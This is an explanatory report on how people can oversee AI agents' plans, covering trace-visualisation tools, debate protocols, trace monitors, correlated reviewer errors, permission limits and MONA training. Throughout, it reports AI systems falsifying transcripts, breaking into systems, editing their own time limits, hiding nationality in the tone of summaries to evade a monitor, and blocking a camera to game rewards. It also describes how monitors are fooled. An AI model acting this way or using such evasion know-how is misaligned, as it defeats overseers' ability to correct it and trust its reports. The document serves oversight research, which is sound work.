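| Confidence in their own judgement (median, 1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Participants described the model's strategy better with either display than with plain text, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the displays. But they became no better at judging whether the model's answer was right. The problems were easy enough that almost everyone judged correctly from the plain text, so the study couldn't have detected much improvement. The timeline seemed easiest to use, but fewer people found the point where the model became confident when using it. That difference was three people out of 18, which could be chance.

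The displays made the biggest measured difference when participants estimated how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work. Their median error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, which is unsurprising because the displays showed the share directly. Some participants were surprised by how much the model rechecked, and one noticed that it had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. The head of IT could use such a map to skip repeated checks and spend her time on the part where the agent chose its plan.

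In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) began by asking nine experienced users to find the errors in a long trace. Some looked first at whether the model's plan was reasonable, others at key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Many found the trace too long and badly organised, and lost track of which conclusions depended on which statements when the model revised earlier steps. To check a claim, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

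The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for errors. A language model identifies the earlier statements that each sentence depends on. One program searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and another tests whether each conclusion follows from the statements before it. Red arcs connect a suspected error to the later steps that rely on it.

ReasonDiag found about 80% of the errors that people had labelled in 13 traces, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. At those rates, a reader of a trace with 20 errors would get about 52 flags, 16 of them correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt would find 13 of the 20 errors with about 30 flags. Chen and colleagues prefer more false alarms to more missed errors, because a missed error can mislead the reader or force her to search the whole trace. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the tool wrongly flagged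 an early step and then later steps that depended on it, so a reader could dismiss many of them together.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces and rated it 6.00 out of 7 for judging correctness and 6.25 for locating errors. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison. The ratings show that people liked the tool and felt able to use it, but not that it made them more accurate.

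One participant's discovery shows what such a map could offer an overseer. The participant found that a model, asked how often a certain baseball player batted in 1977, first gave some statistics with "I'm not sure" and later used them as established facts. The model had also collected facts about another player, Roy White, then dropped him without making the necessary comparison. An overseer could look for abandoned options in a planning agent's trace in the same way. However, participants found the links hard to follow when many steps depended on each other, and traces often have more than 100 steps.

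A map can include only the text that a company makes available. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 OpenAI and Google gave users and developers only summaries of their models' reasoning. ReasonDiag can work with such summaries, but it can't restore an option that a summary left out.

### Sorting thousands of transcripts

ReTrace and ReasonDiag help people read one trace. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, looks for patterns across very large numbers of conversations. A language model writes a short description of each conversation. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a language model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. This lets analysts see what people use Anthropic's models for without reading private conversations.

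Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, searches transcripts of AI agents at work. A user can describe a behaviour in plain words, such as "the agent worked around a restriction", and a language model looks for examples in the transcripts. The software can then group the examples by similarity, and the user can open each one in its original transcript.

These groups don't require anyone to name every feature in advance, as the dispatcher's list of five properties did. If many delivery plans skip the cold store, a group called "skips the cold store" might appear without anyone asking for it. But the groups can only reflect what the plan descriptions include. If a model summarises a plan as "two vans, finished by 11:40", it leaves out the temperature of the insulin, and grouping the summaries can't recover it. Searching the full plans for "medicine left without refrigeration"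 would probably work better, but the dispatcher has to think of that search.

Even an unreliable search could save the dispatcher a lot of reading. Suppose a search tool finds 80 of the 100 plans that leave insulin warm, and 31% of the plans it returns have the fault. (ReasonDiag achieved these rates on single sentences, so they are only an illustration.) She would have about 260 plans to read instead of 10,000. If the tool found nothing, though, she would need to know how often it misses faulty plans before she could be reassured.

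Sorting records can also blur the differences between them or mislabel them. METR's classifier kept confusing two kinds of misconduct in the Hugging Face transcripts. Merging them was an honest solution, but it lost a distinction that an overseer might care about. Software that grouped the agents' messages by topic could easily mislabel PHASEONE as a project stage, a mistake the investigators made at first. A mislabelled group looks as tidy as a correct one, so the reviewer has to read some of the original transcripts.

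### Who decides what the reviewer sees?

A reviewer can't look at everything, so somebody has to decide what to show her. Passi and Singh complain that companies often start with whatever is easy to display, such as a scrolling log of an agent's tool use. They argue for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning cues that help a person recognise a failure in time to act on it.

In the fruit-fly laboratory, an agent can label when a fly's leg is on the ground by comparing the leg's speed with a fixed limit, which the lead researcher sees as a dotted line on a graph. A trained model could use more information, such as the fly's posture, and might also be a valid choice, but the line lets him see the rule and the signal together. A similar graph could show the dispatcher how long each medicine spends outside refrigeration, with a line at the permitted limit. She could then check in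 seconds whether a plan leaves insulin unrefrigerated for too long.

Passi and Singh also want the display to depend on the user and the task. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed records of what an agent did, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning behind it, so the details remain available without filling the screen.

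Choosing good cues requires knowing how a plan can fail. A pharmacist would think of temperature, but the planner's developers might not. They might also reuse the measures that the evaluator scores, such as arrival times and the number of vans. The dispatcher's display would then have the same gaps as the score used to select the plan, so a plan that scored well because of a gap would look good on the display too.

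The properties that are easiest to explain aren't necessarily the most important. Eifler and colleagues kept theirs simple so that participants could remember and check them. That was sensible in an experiment with short sessions, but a company that did the same might leave out harms that are hard to define.

Before the planner runs, the company could reduce these risks by asking pharmacists, drivers and hospital staff what could go wrong. The dispatcher could also read some randomly chosen plans in full, in case everyone has forgotten something. This works best for common faults. If one plan in ten has a fault, she needs to read 29 plans for a 95% chance of reading at least one that has it. If only one in 100 has it, she needs to read 299, which would take about 25 hours. A pharmacist who read only the chosen plan would probably notice the warm insulin much sooner.

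## Can other AI systems review plans on people's behalf?

A company with no pharmacist available could have an AI system check all 10,000 delivery plans for medicines that get too warm. The dispatcher would then read only the plans it flagged. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means methods that let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. The AI review doesn't raise coverage, since a person still reads only a few plans. Whether it helps depends on how much the dispatcher can learn from a review that she can't fully check either.

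### Reviewers inside the planning system

The easiest reviewer to set up is another copy of the model that wrote the plan. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Seth Herd proposes that an agent pass each plan to fresh instances of a language model, which have not seen the work behind it. One instance describes how the plan could fail, and another describes what its worst side effect might be. Other instances answer differently worded questions about how likely each problem is, and a script averages their estimates. If a problem is likely and severe enough, the script has the agent revise the plan or consults a person.

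Suppose one instance suggests that copying the database could delay the invoices, and three others estimate the chance of this at 20%, 30% and 40%. If the company wants to hear about any risk to payments that is more than 10% likely, the script sends the head of IT a question about invoices. She had not thought of invoices herself, so the review has helped even if the estimates are poor.

Herd expects developers to accept such reviews because the reviews also catch plans that wouldn't work. But the fresh instances read the planner's description of the plan, which can pass on a bias or even hidden instructions. He also expects developers to weaken any review that costs too much or rejects too many plans. He does not consider internal review reliable enough for an agent to run without outside supervision.

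In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides the work further. Some models only propose plans, and most of their proposals go unused. Others criticise and compare the proposals to help people choose. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results. The planner must write the plan down so that the agents carrying it out can understand it. Drexler would readily reject a plan with a poor explanation.

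In the comments, one reader objected that a system can go wrong as a whole even if each part does roughly what people want, for instance because every part seeks a larger budget. Another replied that people could never check terabytes of machine instructions themselves, and favoured putting each question to 10 or 20 models and looking for disagreement, which takes 10 or 20 times as much computation. This method works only if the models don't all make the same mistake. Neither proposal comes with an experiment.

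### Debate about a single point

A critic that lists 40 possible problems leaves the head of IT with 40 things to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to narrow them down. Two AI systems give their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. Developers would train both systems on the judges' decisions, so each would learn to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

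Suppose the migration agent tells the head of IT that no safer plan was discarded. This is hard to prove because it covers every alternative, but a critic can disprove it with one counterexample. The critic names the plan that writes each new order to both databases for a week, which is safer because the company could go back to the old database at any time. The agent replies that this plan was impossible because the licence for the old database runs out on Sunday night. The critic answers that the contract allows 30 more days and points to the clause, which the head of IT then reads.

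If the clause is there, the agent loses the debate, and she knows about a safer plan without reading any of the 910 partial plans. If it isn't, the critic loses, but she still doesn't know that the agent's claim is true. The critic's failure is good evidence for the claim only if the critic had access to the whole search and would probably have found a safer plan if there was one.

Irving and colleagues also warn that the debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal. They can't fake the contract here, because the head of IT has her own copy. They may be able to fake the search record, since agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of some transcripts. The company would need software that saves the record where neither debater can change it.

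### What debate could do in theory

In the notation of Irving and colleagues, a debate of two statements can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge says yes". In the migration, q is the task, x is the chosen plan, y is any rival plan, and H is the judge's verdict on whether x is at least as safe as y. The first system picks x and the second tries to find a y that defeats it. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every".

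"AI safety via debate" proves that a debate between two AI systems can answer any question in the class PSPACE if both play optimally. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long it takes. The judge needs only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps in judging also grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. If the same kind of judge checks one system's answer without an opponent to challenge it, the judge can settle only questions in NP, a class that includes whether any schedule meets a given deadline. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

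The proof is easier to picture with a count. Suppose the new database has 1,048,576 records, and the agent claims that exactly 300 are damaged. It must also say how many of those are in each half of the database. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts is wrong too, and the critic says which. The agent then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single record, and the head of IT looks at it. (Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.)

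*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a debate can decide a question in this way, it can still do so when the judge checks only O(log n) points in the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Making the problem 1,000 times larger therefore raises the limit on the judge's checks by a fixed amount rather than multiplying it by 1,000.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always find the best reply, and that the judge is always right about the last disputed point. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and say that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people. The assumption about the debaters has caused the most problems so far.

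### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The dishonest debater chooses many reasonable-sounding claims that would support the false answer, each about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. Some of the claims will then be false, but neither debater knows which.

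RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is a simple illustration. Mathematicians can prove that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims must be false but would have to find a factor to say which.

Suppose the migration agent defends its plan with 1,000 small claims, one of which is false. A head of IT who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. She can't reject all long arguments, because an honest agent may need one too, and a dishonest critic can always claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may only be able to trust an argument if it is short enough to search for flaws or would still hold with a few flaws in it.

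In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If the prover has hidden an error that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many claims. The estimator then wins because the prover can't show which of those probabilities is unreasonable.

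"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" studies debates in which one AI, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. It proves that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can be sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a plan is safe only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the plan has about a 90% chance of being safe, but if each has a 99% chance, that falls to about 37%. The argument is unstable because the conclusion depends on a difference too small for most people to judge. The prover would do better to supply so many overlapping tests that no single one matters much.

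So the method will reject some good plans because the case for them is delicate. For an overseer, that is usually better than approving bad plans, though it could be a serious loss if most ambitious plans are like this. Proofs about debate also need checking. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and three of the authors found and corrected it.

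### Experiments with weaker judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They measured general ability in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 10 games in 11. They used the results to calculate how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger.

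| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. More hopefully, stronger models were better judges but were no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as attackers because more of their faulty programs worked as intended, not because they hid the faults better.

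The estimates already include help from intermediate overseers where that would improve them. People use a weak model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would work only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates of these chains from single games and did not run the chains themselves. The attackers in those games were models instructed to deceive, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person.

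*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people acted as judges. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as the safety of "mirror life". They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general subject. In a comparison group, participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

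| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The change in the second row could easily be chance, though Carro and colleagues describe it as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. Even after a debate, people were wrong 42% of the time on questions with only two answers. An overseer could use debate at this level of accuracy to find points worth checking, but she shouldn't approve deleting a database just because one side won.

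The results were mixed when weaker models replaced the people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite significant. The researchers also had panels of models discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were alike, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite happened on mixed panels. If a company has several copies of one model discuss a plan, the discussion could therefore make their verdict worse.

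*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Two ordinary models did about as well as judges, and models playing particular people were right up to 78.5% of the time. Every kind of judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

The benefit of debate seems to depend largely on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can work better than a single adviser when only the debaters can see the relevant text, because each can quote passages that undermine the other's case. Earlier experiments found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge may already have all the information. Planning often resembles the first case, since an agent has usually read files and test results that the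 head of IT has not.

A single persuasive reviewer may be worse than no reviewer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers. Those advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate. A reviewer that tries to be right would do less harm, but if its developer trains it on whether people accept its recommendations, it may learn to persuade them instead.

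Training systems through debate has a similar weakness. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker model as the judge improved answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI system's feedback.

### Models that read reasoning traces

Developers can also have a model read an agent's reasoning trace for signs of trouble. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed the Hugging Face incident and concluded that such a monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That conclusion is easier to reach afterwards, when investigators know what the monitor should have looked for.

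Yan and colleagues trained a small model that lets the user state the concern in ordinary words. The head of IT could ask whether the agent skipped the backup to save time, or more broadly whether it took unauthorised risks. The model has to decide whether the trace shows this influencing the agent's work, not just whether the agent mentions it. It reads long traces in overlapping pieces and averages the scores of the two most suspicious pieces.

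The researchers tested the model with 32,222 questions about 15,971 traces. Its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so tossing a coin would score 25 out of 100. The model averaged 69.6 on specific concerns and 66.8 on broad ones, compared with 68.3 and 55.1 for the best general-purpose model they tested. On specific concerns, it scored 93 for attempts to get around a model's safety rules, but 49 for deception and 18 for reward hacking, which is worse than a coin toss. Using the same cut-off for every kind of concern may partly explain the low scores.

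If such a monitor catches 83% of faulty plans and clears 83% of sound ones, it scores about 69. With the same accuracy on the dispatcher's 10,000 plans, of which 100 leave insulin warm, it would catch 83 of those 100 and also flag nearly 1,700 sound plans. She would need almost 150 hours to read every flagged plan, compared with more than 800 to read all 10,000.

The other approach is to train the planner to write traces that are easier to monitor. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two models to insert a marker and the new answer whenever their working answer changed. To make the training examples, they interrupted the models after each reasoning step, had them answer immediately, and added the answer to the trace wherever it differed from the previous one. The models did at least as well on their tasks after this training as before.

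In one test, a model had to move around a grid while avoiding hazards such as water, and it failed if it broke too many safety constraints. A program checked each of the model's working answers against a set of rules. If the model was about to make an unsafe move, the program used the last safe move the model had considered instead. The program found a safe move in 80% of these cases and raised the model's success rate from 46% to 96%. This success depended on almost perfect rules, which are much easier to write for a grid than for a hospital delivery. Language models used as monitors struggled to tell safe moves from unsafe ones.

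The markers could also reveal some options that a model would otherwise drop without writing them down. If the migration agent marked each change in its preferred plan, the head of IT might see that the plan had been to write to both databases until the agent took the deadline into account. But Cui and colleagues couldn't get models to use the markers through instructions alone, so the company would depend on a developer to train the model to use them.

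Monitors can fail even when a model's written reasoning is informative. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect a particular behaviour. They studied a model that looks for security holes in code. When they suppressed internal activity linked to a step in its written reasoning, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes of the same kind. This is some evidence that the written step reflected something the model used.

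Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was right, partly right or wrong. They saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, but their majority verdict was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "right". Of the 34 wrong analyses from three different models, the judges marked only 4 as wrong.

In a second study, Li and colleagues found the reverse. A monitor could detect when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven methods of examining the model's internal activity failed to isolate the cause. A simple rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the trace may have added nothing. The head of IT should compare any trace monitor with a check that ignores the trace, using cases where she already knows the answer. Systems can also evade monitors, so a monitor that does well in this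 test may still fail later.

### What ten reviewers are worth

If one AI reviewer is unreliable, a company might use ten. Suppose each misses 20% of faulty plans. If their mistakes were independent, all ten would miss about one faulty plan in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But reviewers trained on similar text in similar ways may well overlook the same faults.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap when they judge which of two answers is better. They made ten judges from five small models, each with two styles of instruction. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much statistical information is

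n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

The three most capable models in the comparison, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The formula gives the following values for larger groups with the same correlations.

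| Number of reviewers | Worth at a correlation of 0.21 | Worth at a correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

However many reviewers the company adds, their combined worth never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 in one case and 1.8 in the other. Hossain and colleagues caution that these numbers don't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

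An overseer needs to know how often every reviewer misses the same fault. Suppose 5% of faults are invisible to all ten reviewers, and each reviewer independently misses about 16% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% in total, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.21. But all ten now miss the same fault in about one case out of 20, compared with one in ten million if their errors were fully independent. One in 20 is only an example, because other patterns of error can have the same correlation but a different rate of shared misses. The planner probably has some of the same blind spots. If the evaluator is a similar model, a search that favours high scores will tend to select plans with faults the evaluator can't see.

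Using AI reviewers from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, however, the most capable models from different companies shared about as many errors with each other as three Google models did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

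In an example from Li and colleagues, a model reported that a program was insecure because its text could contain hidden end-of-text characters. All three judges accepted the analysis, but a human reviewer and an independent expert both rejected it. The attack described in the analysis could not happen, because every function involved stops at the first such character.

### Who checks the reviewers?

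Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to AI monitors on more general grounds in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if the scientists who build a powerful AI system can't understand its thoughts, a weak monitor probably can't either. A monitor clever enough to understand them could itself be dangerous, so people would first need a reason to trust it. They add that developers may respond to alarms by training the system until the alarms stop, which could teach it to hide its thoughts.

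People don't have to trust a reviewer's verdict if it supplies evidence they can check. When a reviewer points to a clause in the contract, the head of IT can read the clause herself without knowing the reviewer's motives or how it works. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of her time. She has to trust the reviewers only when they find nothing, and she can measure how often they miss faults by planting some in the plans. If they catch all of 50 planted faults, she can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 6% of faults of that kind.

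Weak reviewers can also be useful without understanding everything, as long as they make different mistakes from the other reviewers. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The accuracy of the group's majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on general questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on safety questions. But the three most capable models alone reached 93.3% on the general questions, so a more varied group isn't always more accurate.

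This reply is convincing for a database migration or a delivery round, where a person can settle most disputes by looking something up. It is much weaker for the plans that worry Yudkowsky and Soares most, because people may not be able to judge even the last disputed point. Planting faults is also limited, because staff can only plant the kinds they think of, and reviewers may already catch those.

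If ten language models are already reviewing the delivery plans, the most useful addition might be a short program that adds up the minutes each medicine spends outside a refrigerator. The program would miss every other kind of fault, but whatever makes the models overlook the insulin would not affect it.

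## Can people approve limits and kinds of plans instead of single plans?

The company could turn that short program into a rule that no plan may leave insulin outside a refrigerator for more than 30 minutes. The dispatcher would approve the rule once, and the program would apply it to every plan. An overseer can also limit a search by setting its goal, the actions it may use, its budget and the tests a result must pass. The overseer's work no longer grows with the number of candidate plans.

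### Limits set before the search

Passi and Singh call this kind of oversight "steering". Part of it is configuration, which sets boundaries such as the folders an agent can open, the computing time it can use and the actions that need approval. The rest is guidance on how to work within those boundaries, such as correcting a draft plan or supplying part of a solution. For the migration, the head of IT might write the following:

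| Part | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Every customer record in the new database by Monday morning | How the agent gets there |
| Permitted actions | Read the old database, write to the new one | Harm from combinations of permitted actions |
| Budget | Two servers for 18 hours | What else those servers should be doing |
| Tests | Every record matches | Anything nobody tests |

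She also has to decide how much to spell out. The scientists in the fruit-fly laboratory disagreed about this. A minimal prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Passi and Singh add that writing out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating the task.

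A limit is also useless if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran too long, it tried to edit the code to extend its time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose enforcing limits with separate software. Developers write one specification for the whole application, covering its agents, tools and data, the connections between them, and the points where work must pause for a person. It also sets a "behavioral envelope", the range of behaviour the application is allowed. One program coordinates the agents and controls how the application may change while it runs. Another sits between the agents and their tools, applies the rules to their requests and keeps a record. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype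 of some of these mechanisms. An overseer could probably read such a specification much faster than they could read the record of a search. But someone still has to choose a good envelope, because the software can only enforce the one it is given.

### A harmful plan that obeys the rule

Suppose the head of IT writes "no deletion without a backup", and software blocks every deletion from the old database unless a complete backup exists. The agent makes a backup at 10 p.m. on Friday. The shop stays open and takes 40 orders an hour. At noon on Sunday, the agent deletes the old database, which the rule allows. Because of a copying fault, the new database is missing every order placed since the backup. The company loses 1,520 orders, from 38 hours of sales.

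She could require a backup less than an hour old that the agent has already restored on another machine. A plan could still ruin the records by overwriting every delivery address with a blank, which doesn't count as deletion. Giving the agent read-only access to the old database would prevent both deletion and overwriting. But it would also rule out the plan that is easiest to undo, which writes each new order to both databases for a week. None of these rules would protect the invoices.

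A larger search makes such gaps more dangerous because of the selection effect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans put records at risk, and the rule blocks 99 of them. If the risky plan it misses saves time by taking the risk, that plan may well get the highest score. The safety rule in the robot-arm experiment likewise let through more unsafe movements when there were more candidates.

Withholding a permission is safer than attaching a condition to it. The more plans an agent searches, the more likely it is to find one that meets the condition in a harmful way, but no plan can use a password that the agent doesn't have. An agent without the password could still break in, as the agents at OpenAI did in July 2026.

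### Monitoring the objective

The 2023 release of AutoGPT, which pursued a goal by calling a language model repeatedly, prompted a proposal to monitor such a system's objective instead of each plan. A single call to the model probably can't pursue a long-term objective, so it has to pass information about the objective to later calls, normally in ordinary language. An overseer or another model could read those messages and shut the system down if the objective was unacceptable. This could leave much less to review, because 10,000 plans may all serve one objective that fits in a sentence.

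Monitoring fails if the messages hide the objective. Training the whole system for performance might push it towards compressed messages that people can't read. A deceptive model might also hide its objective deliberately, but this would be harder because its messages would have to lead later calls to share the objective without alarming the overseer. According to the proposal, deception is unlikely if developers have tested the underlying model well, but training for performance is a greater concern, and developers may need it to stay competitive.

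Knowing the objective is also not enough, because an agent could sincerely pursue a harmless objective, such as "Move every record by Monday", with the plan that delays the invoices.

### Training a system on steps that people can foresee

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what a system learns in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow:

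r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The system can therefore learn to take an early step only because it makes later rewards easier to collect, even if no person understands why it took that step. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step on

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. She makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

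Suppose the migration agent first writes the tests for its own migration and then carries out the migration. Thorough tests earn 0.9 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, because the migration fails some of them. Easy tests earn 0.8 and then 1.0. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests by 1.8 to 1.6. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, so it favours the thorough tests. If the overseer couldn't tell thorough tests from easy ones and gave both 0.9, MONA would still not push the agent towards easy tests.

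Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. They rewarded tests for being correct but ignored how much the tests covered. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. MONA produced lower measured rewards, but its programs did better on tests the model hadn't written.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through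 the tone of its summaries. One summary described a Welsh applicant's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant described them as "leaving very little disposable income". With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

This experiment weakens the case for monitoring objectives. Ordinary training taught a model to pass hidden information from one step to the next in readable text, although nobody had suggested a code to it.

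The last experiment used a simple grid game. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while agents trained with MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues also tried settings between MONA and ordinary training. Letting the agent plan further ahead tended to improve its performance but made it more likely to block the camera.

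The overseer's approval has to come from her own forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval, the hidden code reappeared. During training, the head of IT would have to reward the steps she expects to work, even if other steps score better in a trial run.

MONA's main drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that people can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to play such a move.

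MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage. MONA also applies only to training. If a company then has the agent write 10,000 complete plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, the search could again select plans that nobody understands.

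Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. The attack on Hugging Face may be a reason to reconsider that advice.

### What a random sample can establish

The dispatcher could judge the planner's output from a random sample instead of restricting the planner. If 1% of plans were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if she reads 300 random plans and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of plans are faulty. This assumes she would notice every fault. If she would notice only half of them, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2% of plans are faulty.

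These figures describe a typical plan, but the company will use the plan with the highest score. Suppose one plan in 10,000 leaves insulin warm and scores highest because it skips the cold store. A random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing it. The dispatcher would be right that fewer than 1% of the plans are faulty, but the company would still deliver spoiled insulin because it would use the faulty plan.

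She could try to allow for the selection by requiring a lower fault rate among plans before any are chosen. Picking the best of 100 makes a faulty plan at most 100 times as likely, so a rate below 0.01% before selection would keep the rate for chosen plans below 1%. To confirm a rate that low, she would have to read about 30,000 plans without finding a fault, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

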